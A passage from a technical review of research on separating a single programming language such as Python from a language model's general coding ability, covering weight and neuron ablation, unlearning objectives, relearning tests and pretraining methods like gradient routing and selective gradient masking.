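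$$R_{Python} = top_k(I_{Python}) \setminus \left( top_k(I_{other\ code}) \cup top_k(I_{\mathcal{W}}) \right).$$

If deleting this set of weights stopped a model from writing Python without affecting its ability to write Java, the two languages would be separable at the level of weights.

Even then, the set might not be the only one. Kum and colleagues tested whether a code region survives changes to the model by compressing or fine-tuning each model in seven ways, giving 21 pairs of original and altered models. Deleting the original region from the altered model still reduced HumanEval scores to zero or nearly zero. But when they repeated the search on the altered models, the new regions typically contained only about 60% of the original region's weights, and in one case 22.4%. Repeating the search on an unaltered model with different text samples recovered over 92% on average, so sampling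 variation can't account for the difference.

Deleting the new region also disabled coding in 20 of the 21 pairs, leaving the model with at most 3 points on HumanEval. Deleting either of two sets of weights can therefore disable coding even when the sets overlap by less than a quarter. The weights common to both regions usually did the most damage, but deleting them alone brought the score to zero in only 4 pairs. A capability region is better understood as one of several sets of weights whose loss breaks coding than as the place where the ability is stored. All the figures come from single runs. Kum and colleagues did not retrain the models after the deletion, so it is unknown how quickly the ability would return.

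### Neurons that are active in one language

A more direct search compares the programming languages with one another. Kargaran and colleagues did this for eleven programming languages and English with a method called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Like the simplest measure in selective pruning, LAPE counts how often a neuron's activation is above zero. It then compares many languages at once instead of two datasets:

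1. Run the model on text in each language $z$ and record the share of tokens, $p^z$, on which the neuron is active.
2. Divide these shares by their sum, which gives values $p'^z$ that add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy, $-\sum_z p'^z \ln p'^z$.
4. Keep the neurons with the lowest entropy that are also active on more than about 55% of the tokens in at least one language.

The entropy is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language, and $\ln 12 \approx 2.48$ for a neuron that fires equally often in all twelve. Kargaran and colleagues chose about 400 neurons per language, set them to zero, and measured how much perplexity rose on each language.

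The method mostly worked in Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting one language's neurons raised perplexity on that language more than on the others, and deleting more of them usually widened the gap. The method worked poorly, though, for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama 7B, an older Llama model with much additional training on code, it found effective neurons only for English. When the researchers deleted more than 12,500 neurons from CodeLlama, perplexity sometimes rose more on other languages than on the intended one. They suspect that the extra training on code made the model's programming neurons more widely shared, but they tested only two models.

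A weakness of entropy as a measure of specificity may explain part of the trouble with C# and Java. A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens in both languages and on none in the others has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A neuron that is active on 60% of Java tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of the other eleven languages has an entropy of about 1.22. LAPE therefore ranks the neuron shared by C# and Java as more specific, and deleting it harms performance in both languages.

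The model also associates some languages more closely than others. Kargaran and colleagues took 581 pieces of code, each available in seven languages, and checked how often the model's internal vector for a piece was closer to the vector for its translation than to that of any unrelated piece. C# matched the other languages best overall, with Java and the rest of the C family close behind. Python matched them less well, and it matched JavaScript best. By this measure, Python should be easier to separate from general coding ability than Java, so results for Python may make the general problem look easier than it is.

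The location of the neurons gives some indication of their function. Most neurons LAPE selected were in the first five layers, with a second group about two thirds of the way up. Those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the last three layers, where the model determines its output token. Llama 3.1 had more of these exclusive neurons than CodeLlama, which is consistent with its better separation.

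### Testing the same neurons on programs that run

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) also applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, but with a less favourable result. They used five languages and measured the share of problems solved instead of perplexity. A problem counted as solved if at least one of three generated programs passed its tests. The table shows the percentage change in this share.

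| Neurons deleted | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,549 | −3.6 | −5.8 | +4.6 | −2.6 | +6.1 |
| Java | 1,693 | −5.4 | +4.3 | +3.1 | −2.6 | +21.2 |
| Python | 2,752 | −17.9 | −20.3 | −7.7 | −15.4 | −36.4 |
| Go | 1,260 | −14.3 | −8.7 | +1.5 | −2.6 | +18.2 |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | −7.1 | −10.1 | −10.7 | −10.3 | +15.2 |
| Common to all five | 14,304 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

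None of the deletions lowered the score of the intended language most. Deleting the "Python" neurons lowered the Python score least and the JavaScript score most. Kargaran and colleagues found that JavaScript was the closest language to Python inside the model. Deleting the "JavaScript" neurons improved the JavaScript score. Small changes in the table are probably noise (the 7.7% drop in Python is only 3.6 percentage points), but the fall in JavaScript from 40.85% to 26.00% is hard to dismiss as noise. The last row is less informative than it appears because the deleted set was at least five times as large as any of the others, and the table has no control of the same size.

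Both studies may be right about what they measured. Perplexity covers every token in a file, so a neuron could affect perplexity without affecting whether a program works. Yin and colleagues also deleted several times as many neurons per language. With only five languages, they had fewer chances to detect that a neuron was shared.

Their own remedy is a score that takes account of a neuron's effect on the loss. For a neuron $n$ with activation $a_n(s)$ on a code sample $s$, the score for language $L$ is the average over that language's samples of

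$$|a_n(s)| \cdot \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)} \right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. A neuron that is often active but changes nothing in the output scores close to zero, which removes one fault of both LAPE and selective pruning. Yin and colleagues call a neuron specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other, and they keep only the top 1% of neurons. The language-specific neurons came to less than 0.7% of the total in Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.5% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The Llama model had 4,656 for Python but only 315 for Go.

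Yin and colleagues conclude that code models contain both language-specific and universal neurons. But their threshold is lenient for removing a language. A "Python" neuron with a score of 3 in Python may have a score of 2 in JavaScript, so deleting it could do two thirds as much harm to JavaScript as to Python. The set of languages also includes Java but not C#, and JavaScript but not its close relative TypeScript, so a neuron shared by either pair would still look specific to one language.

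### Comparison with human languages

Single human languages seem easier to isolate than single programming languages. Kargaran and colleagues cite earlier work by Tang and others, who devised LAPE, as evidence that neurons specific to French or another non-English language are easy to find. They call the result for programming languages inconsistent.

English is the exception among human languages because deleting its neurons tends to damage the others as well. Models trained mostly on English appear to use English-like representations on the way to producing French, so French depends on English more than the reverse. However, Kargaran and colleagues found that deleting English neurons from their models had very little effect on programming languages.

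The explanation may be that nearly every word in a French article is French, while a Java file shares most of its words with other programming languages or with English. A model can therefore learn far more that is useful only for French than only for Java. However, French and English are less alike than Java and C#, so Portuguese and Spanish would make a better test.

### Cutting along directions instead of units

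All the searches so far delete neurons or weights, and superposition is a reason to doubt that either is the right unit. If a feature is a direction across many neurons, we can try removing that direction instead. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, Python lay at $(1, 0)$, Java at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and French at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Subtracting each activation's component along the Java direction reduces Java to zero. Python becomes about $(0.75, 0.43)$ and French $(-0.75, -0.43)$. Their readings both fall from 1 to 0.75, but the network can still tell them apart easily.

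Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, learn such edits by training. They freeze each weight matrix $W_0$ and add a correction to its output, so that an input $x$ gives

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x,$$

where $A$ has only $r = 2$ rows, $B$ has only two columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The correction can respond to just two directions in the input, although it may alter every weight in the matrix a little. Training reduces the difference between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, until the model no longer prefers, say, "bonjour" to "adios" as the French for "hello". A second term penalises any effect the correction has on general text.

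Fu and colleagues report that this removes chosen abilities from Llama-3.2-1B and preserves others. Their 24 test abilities include translation, moral reasoning and arithmetic, but not programming. Applying the method to Python would require plenty of Java and JavaScript in the protected text, because the penalty protects only the abilities that text exercises. Such training may also hide an ability instead of removing it. The loss, as printed in the paper, keeps falling after the two answers become equally likely, which pushes the model to prefer the wrong answer. A model that does so reliably must still be able to recognise the right one.

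### Where the disagreement comes from

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Study | What the researchers cut | What they compared the target with | Test after the cut | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Neurons and residual dimensions | Nothing (scores from Python only) | Loss on Python | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Weights | Nothing (scores from code only) | Python programs, general tests | No |
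| Kum and colleagues | Weights | Wikipedia text | Python programs, general tests | No |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Neurons | Ten other programming languages and English | Perplexity on all languages | No |
| Yin and colleagues, with LAPE | Neurons | Four other programming languages | Programs in all five languages | No |

The choice of comparison is probably the main reason these results differ. Kum and colleagues compared code with prose and found a region that matters much more to code. The two groups that compared programming languages with one another got mixed results, and most of the failures involved closely related languages. Code was thus easier to separate from prose than programming languages were from one another, the same order of difficulty that Pochinkov and Schoots found by pruning older models with different estimates of importance. The finding that code has its own weights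 is therefore consistent with the finding that Python has no clear neurons of its own.

It is less clear whether the unit of analysis matters. Single weights allow finer cuts than neurons, and cutting weights produced the most selective result above, in which Mistral lost its coding ability but almost none of its common sense. But none of these studies cut both weights and neurons using the same comparison on the same model, so the advantage could come from subtracting the text.

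Deleting parts of a network without retraining shows whether the network currently depends on them, while retraining afterward shows whether other parts can take over. All three models depend on the code region by the first test, but theRETRAINING test has not been done on it. Python neurons did poorly on the retraining test in the one model where Michaud and colleagues tried it, but they used so much training data that the test was severe. An informative experiment would delete a Python region of the kind defined above, test the model on programs in Python and its closest relatives, and then retrain it briefly on Python, using a model that had never seen Python as the baseline.

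The locations of the language-specific neurons suggest how that experiment might turn out. Yin and colleagues found that lower layers mostly encode the syntax of particular languages, while middle layers represent what a program does, largely independently of the language. Together with the exclusive neurons that Kargaran and colleagues found near the output, this suggests that a network uses partly separate components to read and write Python but does much of the reasoning in between with components shared across languages. Deleting the Python-specific components might leave a model unable to write valid Python but quick to learn it, roughly as Qwen was with Gleam.

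## Unlearning a sub-domain after training

Unlearning tries to remove Python by training the finished model a little further, so that every weight can change by a small amount. This is less blunt than deleting neurons or weights, which must each be either kept or removed. One term in the training objective worsens performance on Python (the forget set), and usually another protects performance on other code (the retain set). The two terms often push the same weights in opposite directions.

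### The main objectives

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, note that ascent alone causes a large drop in a model's usefulness, so most versions also keep training on the retain set:

$$L(\theta) = L_{retain}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{forget}(\theta).$$

The toy gradients used earlier, $g_{Python} = (2, 1, 0)$ and $g_{Java} = (2, 0, 1)$, show how the terms interfere. One step on this objective, with Python as the forget set and Java as the retain set, changes the losses by approximately

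$$\Delta L_{Python} = \eta\,(5\lambda - 4), \qquad \Delta L_{Java} = \eta\,(4\lambda - 5).$$

The Python loss rises only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8, and the Java loss rises too once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the Python loss rises by 0.01 per step, compared with 0.05 for ascent alone, because the retain term cancels four fifths of the increase. For two domains with gradients of the same length but an inner product of only 1, as code and prose might have, any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 5 would raise the loss on the first without raising it on the second. Overlap therefore narrows the range of usable settings and slows the removal. In a fully trained model the retain gradient starts out small, so the protective term has little effect until some damage has occurred.

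Each token's term in the forget loss, $\ln(1/q)$, also grows without limit as the probability $q$ of the right token approaches zero. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used a variant called weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each term by $q^\alpha$ to focus on tokens that the model predicts confidently. In Python, those include closing brackets and repeated variable names, which are just as predictable in Java, so the weighting might direct much of the damage at skills the two languages share.

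Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) makes the model uncertain on the forget set instead of wrong. If $H_{forget}$ is the average entropy of its next-token probabilities there, the objective is

$$L(\theta) = L_{retain}(\theta) - \lambda\, H_{forget}(\theta).$$

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the forget term can't grow forever. Suppose a context, such as the middle of an English comment, is equally common in both sets and looks the same to the network. Only two tokens are possible there, and the same one is always right. The retain term pushes its probability towards 1, the forget term pushes it towards 0.5, and at $\lambda = 1$ the sum is lowest at about 0.78. Predictions in this context then get as much worse for Java as for Python. The chance of getting 20 such tokens in a row right is below 1%. Gradient ascent would leave the prediction intact with $\lambda$ below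 1 and destroy it with $\lambda$ above 1.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's internal vectors. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ their values before unlearning, $u$ a random direction and $c$ a constant. RMU minimises

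$$\text{average over forget data of } \|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \text{average over retain data of } \|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2.$$

The first term replaces meaningful activations with noise, and the second keeps activations on the other data close to their original values. If a Python token and a Java token have the same activations, both end up at $(c\,u + \alpha h_0)/(1 + \alpha)$. With $\alpha = 9$, that is a tenth of the way from $h_0$ to the random target $c\,u$. The two terms no longer conflict if the network can distinguish the languages and disrupt only Python. But RMU changes only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, so whatever the other layers store about Python remains.

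The last method needs no combined objective. One fine-tunes a copy of the model on Python, takes the difference between the new and old weights (the task vector), and subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\,(\theta_{Python} - \theta_0).$$

Unlearning with a task vector subtracts a weight difference, whereas Giagnorio and colleagues added one so that their Gleam model could follow instructions. After brief fine-tuning on Python, the task vector is roughly $-\eta\, g_{Python}$, so subtracting it amounts to a gradient ascent step without a retain term. In the toy example, Java loses four fifths as much as Python whatever the value of $\lambda$.

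### Measuring entanglement

The toy calculations suggest that unlearning should do more harm when the two sets have more in common inside the network. To test this, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues defined an entanglement score. Let $\phi_i$ be the vector that the network computes for example $i$ just before its final layer, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ the average vectors of the retain set $R$ and forget set $S$, and $\mu$ the average over both. Then

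$$ES = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \|\phi_j - \mu_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_S - \mu\|^2\right)}.$$

The numerator measures how widely each set is spread, and the denominator measures how far apart the sets are. In one dimension, for example, a retain set at 0 and 2 and a forget set at 4 and 6 give a score of 0.5. Moving the forget set to 1 and 3, so that the sets interleave, raises the score to 8.

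The researchers used image classifiers and forget sets of 3,000 training images. They sorted the images by distance from the overall average and drew forget sets from different parts of the list, which gave low, medium and high entanglement scores. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without those images. Every algorithm came closer to the retrained model when entanglement was lower. Methods that taught the model wrong labels did especially badly at high entanglement, perhaps because a wrong label for one image also changed the model's predictions for its close neighbours in the retain set.

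This experiment changed the data, so the forget sets may have differed in other ways. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and algorithms fixed and changed the model. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They sent the updates from biology articles to a small group of weights during the last part of training, which ranged from 0% to 100% of the steps across the models. The longer they did this, the further biology separated from the other subjects in the final layer, by three measures, including a version of the entanglement score.

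They then unlearned biology from all six models and compared them once each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4. Weighted gradient ascent and RMU harmed performance on the retain set about a quarter as much in the most disentangled models as in the model with ordinary training. A third method, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their old values, and its objective contains no forget data. For this method, the difference was only 1.3-fold, with overlapping error ranges.

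The experiment is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. It isn't quite conclusive because the special training may have changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. The models are also small, and biology is much easier to distinguish from most of Wikipedia than Python is from Java.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

An average over the retain set can hide severe damage to the subjects closest to the target. In the Wikipedia experiment, performance on medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, fell more than performance on the retain set. The unlearning methods never trained on these subjects, so no term in the objective protected them.

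Including a subject in the retain set doesn't always preserve a model's knowledge of it. *TOFU* (2024) tested unlearning on facts about invented authors. As one Llama model forgot 5% of these authors under gradient ascent with a retain term, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, even though those authors were in the retain set. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less.

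Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, found a similar gradient among academic subjects. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics articles, which raised its perplexity on them from 5.60 to 28.14. Perplexity on physics nearly doubled, from 5.48 to 10.64. It rose by about 42% on chemistry, 23% on biology and 2% on linguistics. They treat this ordering as a sign of precision, but the loss on physics is considerable.

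Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took a finer measurement in *RippleBench*. They started with 584 topics from the biology questions in WMDP, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each topic, and had a language model write about 353,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Distance is how dissimilar the articles are according to a text-embedding model. They tested Llama3-8B-Instruct after eight unlearning methods. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them the loss shrank with distance. It shrank smoothly with Erasure of Language Memory, but gradient ascent with a retain term caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same models had reported only minimal losses on a general-knowledge exam.

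Rinberg and colleagues also cite the paper that introduced RMU as recording damage to knowledge of ordinary biology. They call such damage to related knowledge a ripple effect and distinguish two causes. Some related knowledge must be removed because a model could otherwise use it to rebuild the target knowledge. Other knowledge is lost by accident because two concepts often appear together in the training text.

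The ripple curves were almost identical in four model families, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the curves depend on the unlearning method rather than on the model. That seems to conflict with the Wikipedia experiment, in which the model made a fourfold difference. The likely explanation is that the developers of all four families didn't try to separate biology from anything else during training, so entanglement probably varied little between families.

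Unlearning can also do the most damage to the most connected knowledge within the forget set. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact was linked to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a term that keeps outputs close to the original model's, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25. A different unlearning method weakened the relationship but didn't reverse it. The paper suggests that ascent repeatedly changes the weights that many of the facts share. If this holds for code, ascent on Python would do the most damage to the parts of Python that other languages also need.

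### Unlearning one programming language

Zhao, Du and colleagues made a model unlearn programming languages one at a time to find out what each kind of pretraining data contributes. Their 48 targets included 15 languages, such as Python, C and HTML, and 17 algorithms, such as sorting and binary search.

The unlearning method GRACE alternates between gradient ascent on 2,000 samples of the target text and ordinary training on other text. Whenever perplexity on the other text rises above its original level, GRACE trains on a random sample of that text until perplexity returns to that level, then resumes the ascent. It stops when the target text is as hard for the model to predict as a scrambled version was before unlearning. The scrambled version is made by cutting the token sequence into short pieces and shuffling them.

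The table gives the percentage of problems solved afterwards in two sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| Python | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| HTML | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| C++ | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| Java | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Shell | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| JavaScript | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| PHP | 17.6 | 12.8 |
| One algorithm (range over 17) | 6.2–10.0 | 0.0–6.1 |

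Unlearning Python removed nearly all of the model's measured ability to write Python, while unlearning Java, JavaScript or PHP left most of that ability in place. This is encouraging for separation, but both tests are in Python, so they don't show whether the model could still write Java after unlearning Python, which is the crucial comparison. They also don't confirm that unlearning Java removed the model's ability to write Java.

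The scores are also erratic. Unlearning HTML almost eliminated the model's ability to solve MBPP problems but slightly improved its HumanEval score. A model that had lost Python would fail both tests, so the MBPP result may reflect a problem with the format of that test. Llama-2-7B was already weak at programming before unlearning, and 12.8% of HumanEval is only 21 problems.

GRACE protected performance on other text unevenly. After Python was removed, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, barely changed (74.0 before, 74.3 after), and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by two points. But the score on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 32.7 to 7.1. Restoring the average perplexity on a mixture of text evidently doesn't restore every ability that depends on that text.

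Removing one algorithm usually damaged Python programming more than removing another programming language did. Zhao, Du and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of algorithms doesn't depend on particular languages, which would fit the evidence that program logic transfers. But the result could have a simpler explanation. They represented every algorithm in C++, Java, JavaScript, pseudocode and Python, so each algorithm's forget set contained Python programs, and solutions to short problems resemble the test answers much more than ordinary GitHub files do.

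They also examined the loss on each token of a single Python snippet after the model had unlearned different languages. Removing C, C++ or Shell raised the loss considerably, mostly in comments and in keywords that the languages share. Removing HTML or SQL had little effect. One snippet is weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect given the content that source files share.

The stopping rule may also be too strict. A model trained on Java but never on Python would predict a real Python file much better than a scrambled one, because it could still predict the comments, the names and much of the logic. If a model keeps its Java ability but predicts real Python no better than scrambled text, it has probably learned to suppress predictions it could otherwise make.

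No unlearning study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed one programming language and then tested the others by running programs. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) came close. It suppressed Python coding while preserving school mathematics, and separately suppressed one human language while preserving others. Its more successful method records the range of feed-forward activations that Python problems produce. If a new request produces activations inside that range, the system stops and returns an error message. For most targets, performance fell by more than 80% on the unwanted skill and by less than 10% on the others. However, the weights don't change, so this meets only the weakest standard of removal. The method might also block Java requests, since it only needs to distinguish Python from mathematics.

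Even removing something smaller than a language, such as copyrighted programs or outdated library functions, has proved difficult. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods left models practically unusable for generating code, and proposed an alternative that preserved more of their ability. *UNBIND* (2026) reports that several methods stopped models from reproducing the target code but substantially worsened their performance on independent programming tasks. A low score on the target can therefore reflect a general loss of coding ability.

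The design of *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) could be adapted to whole languages. For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder, the paper uses a forget set of 3,043 examples covering 81 outdated library functions, and another 15,215 examples covering 3,995 functions to check for side effects. An equivalent test for Python would need a large set of problems in Java, JavaScript and other closely related languages.

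### Whether the ability is gone

Low scores immediately after unlearning don't show that the weights have lost anything. In their test for hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger unlearned five groups of 157 facts, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The recovery rate was

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth group after the same retraining}}.$$

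The experiments used mainly Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. The main comparison allowed unlearning to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. The recovery rate exceeded 88% in every case for facts the model had learned in pretraining.

The retain term doesn't explain why retraining recovers forgotten facts. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts. Removing the retain term often made no difference either. The methods seem to train the model not to produce the facts in general, and retraining on some of them undoes this for the rest.

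For invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, the recovery rate was lower, at under 35%, with gradient ascent and with incorrect answers, but it remained high with RMU. Tests that first teach a model fictitious facts, as *TOFU* does, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

The same test can't answer the question for Python. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that is hard to divide into independent parts, because practising loops also helps with functions. Testing a skill therefore requires a comparison with a model that never saw the data, which takes more compute.

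Researchers have tried to make unlearning resistant to later fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. With a thorough enough search of training settings, retraining raised accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model did. Weight divergence regularisation is instead meant to move the model away from the weights that held the ability, but in the Wikipedia experiment it harmed performance on the retain set about a hundred times as much as RMU did.

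The old weights let Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual model relearn Korean quickly, so a more radical option is to discard them. In distillation after unlearning, one first suppresses the ability, then trains a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new network learns only what those outputs reveal, so it should not inherit a hidden ability. This method requires another substantial training run, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the original training data.

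### Why keeping the parent domain should make relearning cheap

Even perfect removal of Python might not last, because the model keeps most of what it needs to relearn the language. This is an inference, mainly from how quickly Qwen learned Gleam, since Zhao, Du and colleagues did not retrain their unlearned models on the removed languages. Distillation wouldn't prevent relearning, because a student that copies the teacher's Java also acquires the logic that Java shares with Python.

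The size of the relearning test matters for the same reason. Roland and colleagues' test uses about half a million tokens, while Qwen's training on Gleam used 140 million. After half a million tokens, a model put through unlearning might perform as poorly in Python as one never trained on it, but after 140 million, both might program well in it.

Removing all coding ability from a model that otherwise handles only prose should give more lasting protection than removing one programming language, since English alone provides much less of what a programmer needs. If so, a sub-domain is harder to separate than its parent domain, because removing it does more collateral damage and leaves less to relearn for anyone who wants the ability back.

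## Isolating a sub-domain during pretraining

Unlearning starts after training has already mixed Python with other code in the model. Developers can also act during pretraining, by leaving out the unwanted data or by controlling which weights learn from it. Roland and colleagues tested both approaches on Lisp and found that each made models much worse at predicting Lisp, with little loss of general performance.

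### Data filtering and the compute ratio

Data filtering is the yardstick for the other removal methods, but even a model that never saw Lisp can predict some of it, because other languages teach part of it. This Lisp function returns the active users in a list, much like the end of the earlier Python example:

```lisp
(defun active-users (users)
  (remove-if-not #'active-p users))
```

A model trained without Lisp would not learn to predict `defun`, or a function's name after the opening bracket instead of before it. But it could still learn from other languages that a name like `users` is likely to reappear and that every opening bracket needs a closing one.

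Roland and colleagues measure this partial ability with the compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each dataset $i$ about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve that gives the loss after $s$ training steps:

$$L_i(s) = A_i\,(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i},$$

where $A_i$, $s_{0,i}$ and $\alpha_i$ are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss $\ell$:

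$$L_i^{-1}(\ell) = (A_i/\ell)^{1/\alpha_i} - s_{0,i}.$$

The compute ratio of a model $M$ on dataset $D_i$ is the step that matches its loss, divided by the step that matches the baseline's final loss:

$$CR(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M, D_i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M_{baseline}, D_i))}.$$

Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the compute ratio. For example, suppose the baseline finishes with a loss of 1.00, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $s_0$ is zero. A model with a loss of 1.07 then has a ratio of $(1/1.07)^{10}$, or about 0.51, so it predicts the data about as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A loss of 1.30 gives a ratio of about 0.07.

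The closest published figure for a model that never saw Lisp is 0.103, from Roland and colleagues' project page. The figure is for a model trained on general data without Lisp files and then given a small add-on for virology. The baseline reached the same loss on Lisp about a tenth of the way through training, after reading roughly 4 million of its 40 million Lisp tokens and a tenth of everything else. The other nine tenths of the general data, including about two billion tokens of other code, therefore improved Lisp prediction only about as much as 4 million tokens of Lisp did.

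Filtering needs accurate labels, which are expensive for large datasets. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data. Programming languages are easier to label because of their file extensions, though Lisp also appears in tutorials and forum posts. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed abilities, as Anthropic points out, so a developer who wants versions with and without an ability has to train two models.

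### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets a network train on all the data but restricts which parts learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how the error signal travels back through the network. Let $v$ be a value computed inside the network, and let $u$ run over the values that depend directly on it. The modified gradient is

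$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If some are 0 for a particular text, the error signal stops at those connections, so the text doesn't update the weights behind them by that route. The model's prediction stays the same, because $\alpha$ affects only the backward pass.

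Cloud and colleagues used this to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. The procedure had three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train on all the stories, but on selected tokens in the forget set, reduce or even reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers.
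3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

When all the forest stories had labels, data filtering was the most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the topic than filtering, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the models worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

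In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the neurons assigned to these tokens also harmed performance on general text, raising the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and about 1.9 on web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and brief retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the virology figure, so the method had isolated more than those words.

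### The absorption effect

Gradient routing can outperform filtering when labels are missing because the chosen neurons also learn related material that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that routing some of the data creates features in the chosen neurons that also help the network predict similar unlabelled data. This would reduce the network's errors on that data, leaving a weaker training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

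Absorption can also extend beyond the intended target. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, but that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and other American places. Similarly, neurons reserved for Python might absorb features that the network also uses for JavaScript, and deleting those neurons would then damage its JavaScript ability. Training on JavaScript with the Python neurons switched off should reduce this risk, because the rest of the network would have to learn those features too.

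### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues include that safeguard in a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted data and treat each text according to its label:

| Text | Active in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network | Reserved weights only |
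| Labelled as wanted | Everything except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

In the earlier toy model, the gradients were $g_{Python} = (2, 1, 0)$ and $g_{Java} = (2, 0, 1)$, and both languages used the first weight. If the second weight is reserved for Python, masking changes the Python gradient to $(0, 1, 0)$. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on Python lowers the Python loss by 0.01 instead of 0.05 and, to first order, leaves the Java loss unchanged. Python can still use the first weight, but only the Java data trains it. Deleting the second weight therefore removes everything the model learned from the Python data, but not what it learned about Python from the Java data.

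Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They then hid the labels of some Spanish stories to measure how much Spanish leaked into the general weights. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the second token count divided by the first, here about 0.007. Filtering would have a leakage of 1, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

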